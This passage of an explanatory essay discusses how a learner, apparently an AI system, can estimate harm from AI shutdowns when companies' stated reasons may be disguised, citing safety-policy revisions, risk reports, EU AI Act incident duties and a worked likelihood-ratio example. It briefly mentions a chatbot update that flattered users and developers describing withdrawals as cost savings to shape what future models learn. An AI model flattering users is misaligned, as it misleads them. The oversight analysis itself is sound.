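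A threshold is useful to a learner only if the company keeps to it. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the original policy bound the company to the mast, though Anthropic had always called it a living document. Anthropic has changed the definition of "highly capable" since February, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework now that models are reaching thresholds mostly set in 2023. Both revisions may be justified, but a learner has to know which rule was in force on the day of each decision.

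### Publishing findings separately from the decision

A company can publish what it knows about a system's harm without shutting the system down. The learner then doesn't have to infer the harm from the shutdown decision, and it also gets evidence about systems that stay in use.

Anthropic's policy now requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. The company promises to acknowledge significant risks even when it goes ahead because competitors' models are just as risky. A report that admitted this would be much more useful to a learner than knowing only that the model was still running.

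Anthropic writes these reports itself and may redact them. It must get outside review only if a report covers highly capable models and omits information that matters for judging the risk, or if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for it. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and must be free to publish criticism. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They might learn why the company stopped something as well as what it announced.

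Post-mortems, which are detailed accounts of what went wrong, can also add information after an incident. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update is more informative than the rollback because it describes which tests the company ran and which warnings it discounted. First accounts can be wrong, though, as Anthropic's was after the hacking tests.

The law can require reports that companies wouldn't volunteer. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, such as major damage to property, within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. The duty applies whether or not the provider stops the system. Under Article 20, a provider that withdraws, disables or recalls a high-risk system because it is dangerous must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

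These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A similar reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers followed a year later.

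Incident reports go to regulators, who have to protect trade secrets, so a learner may never see the details. The reports also depend on somebody noticing the harm, so a provider that doesn't look for incidents will have few to report.

### What the learner can do

A learner can allow for several possible causes of a shutdown, and for the chance that the stated reason is not the real one. For each cause, it multiplies the probability that people would stop a harmful system for that cause by the probability that they would then give the stated reason. It adds up these products, repeats the calculation for a harmless system, and divides the first total by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

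Take the case where companies disguise half of the stops over harm if the system really is harmful and a tenth if it isn't. People stop 60% of harmful systems over harm and 12% over cost, and 20% and 24% of harmless ones. If the stated reason is cost, the totals are

harmful: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.42

harmless: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.26

The ratio is 1.6, which raises a 10% chance of harm to 15%. A learner that took every reason at face value would have lowered the chance to 5%.

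The correction makes no difference to routine retirements, where the ratio stays close to 1, but it matters for products that would otherwise have stayed on sale.

The public record doesn't show how often people disguise their reasons for shutting a system down. Stanford's notice about Alpaca, for example, gave both cost and weak filters as reasons, without ranking them. A learner that guesses how often disguise happens could do worse than one that ignores stated reasons.

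Researchers could estimate them by testing systems that people have stopped. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models, so researchers could in principle run a random sample and test them for harm. In the earlier example with publicity, people stopped 186 systems and 23% were harmful, but a learner that gave too much weight to people's judgment estimated 68%. Testing 30 of the 186 at random would usually measure the harmful share to within about 15 percentage points, which is enough to expose the mistake. Comparing the results with the stated reasons for the shutdowns would also show how often companies disguise harm. The long follow-up of Bexxar's patients was a similar test of one drug, with results 12 years after it left the market.

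Such tests also miss some problems. OpenAI's checks missed the sycophancy that users noticed within days, and a laboratory can't easily reproduce months of conversation between a lonely person and a chatbot. Complaints, incident reports and records of repairs could reveal some of what the tests miss, as long as the learner doesn't count the same evidence twice when a company has already acted on it.

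Companies may also change what they write once they know that AI systems learn from it. A developer could describe every withdrawal as a cost saving so that its next model doesn't learn to associate the company's products with harm. Tests on a random sample of stored models would be much harder for the developer to influence if somebody else chose the sample and designed the tests.
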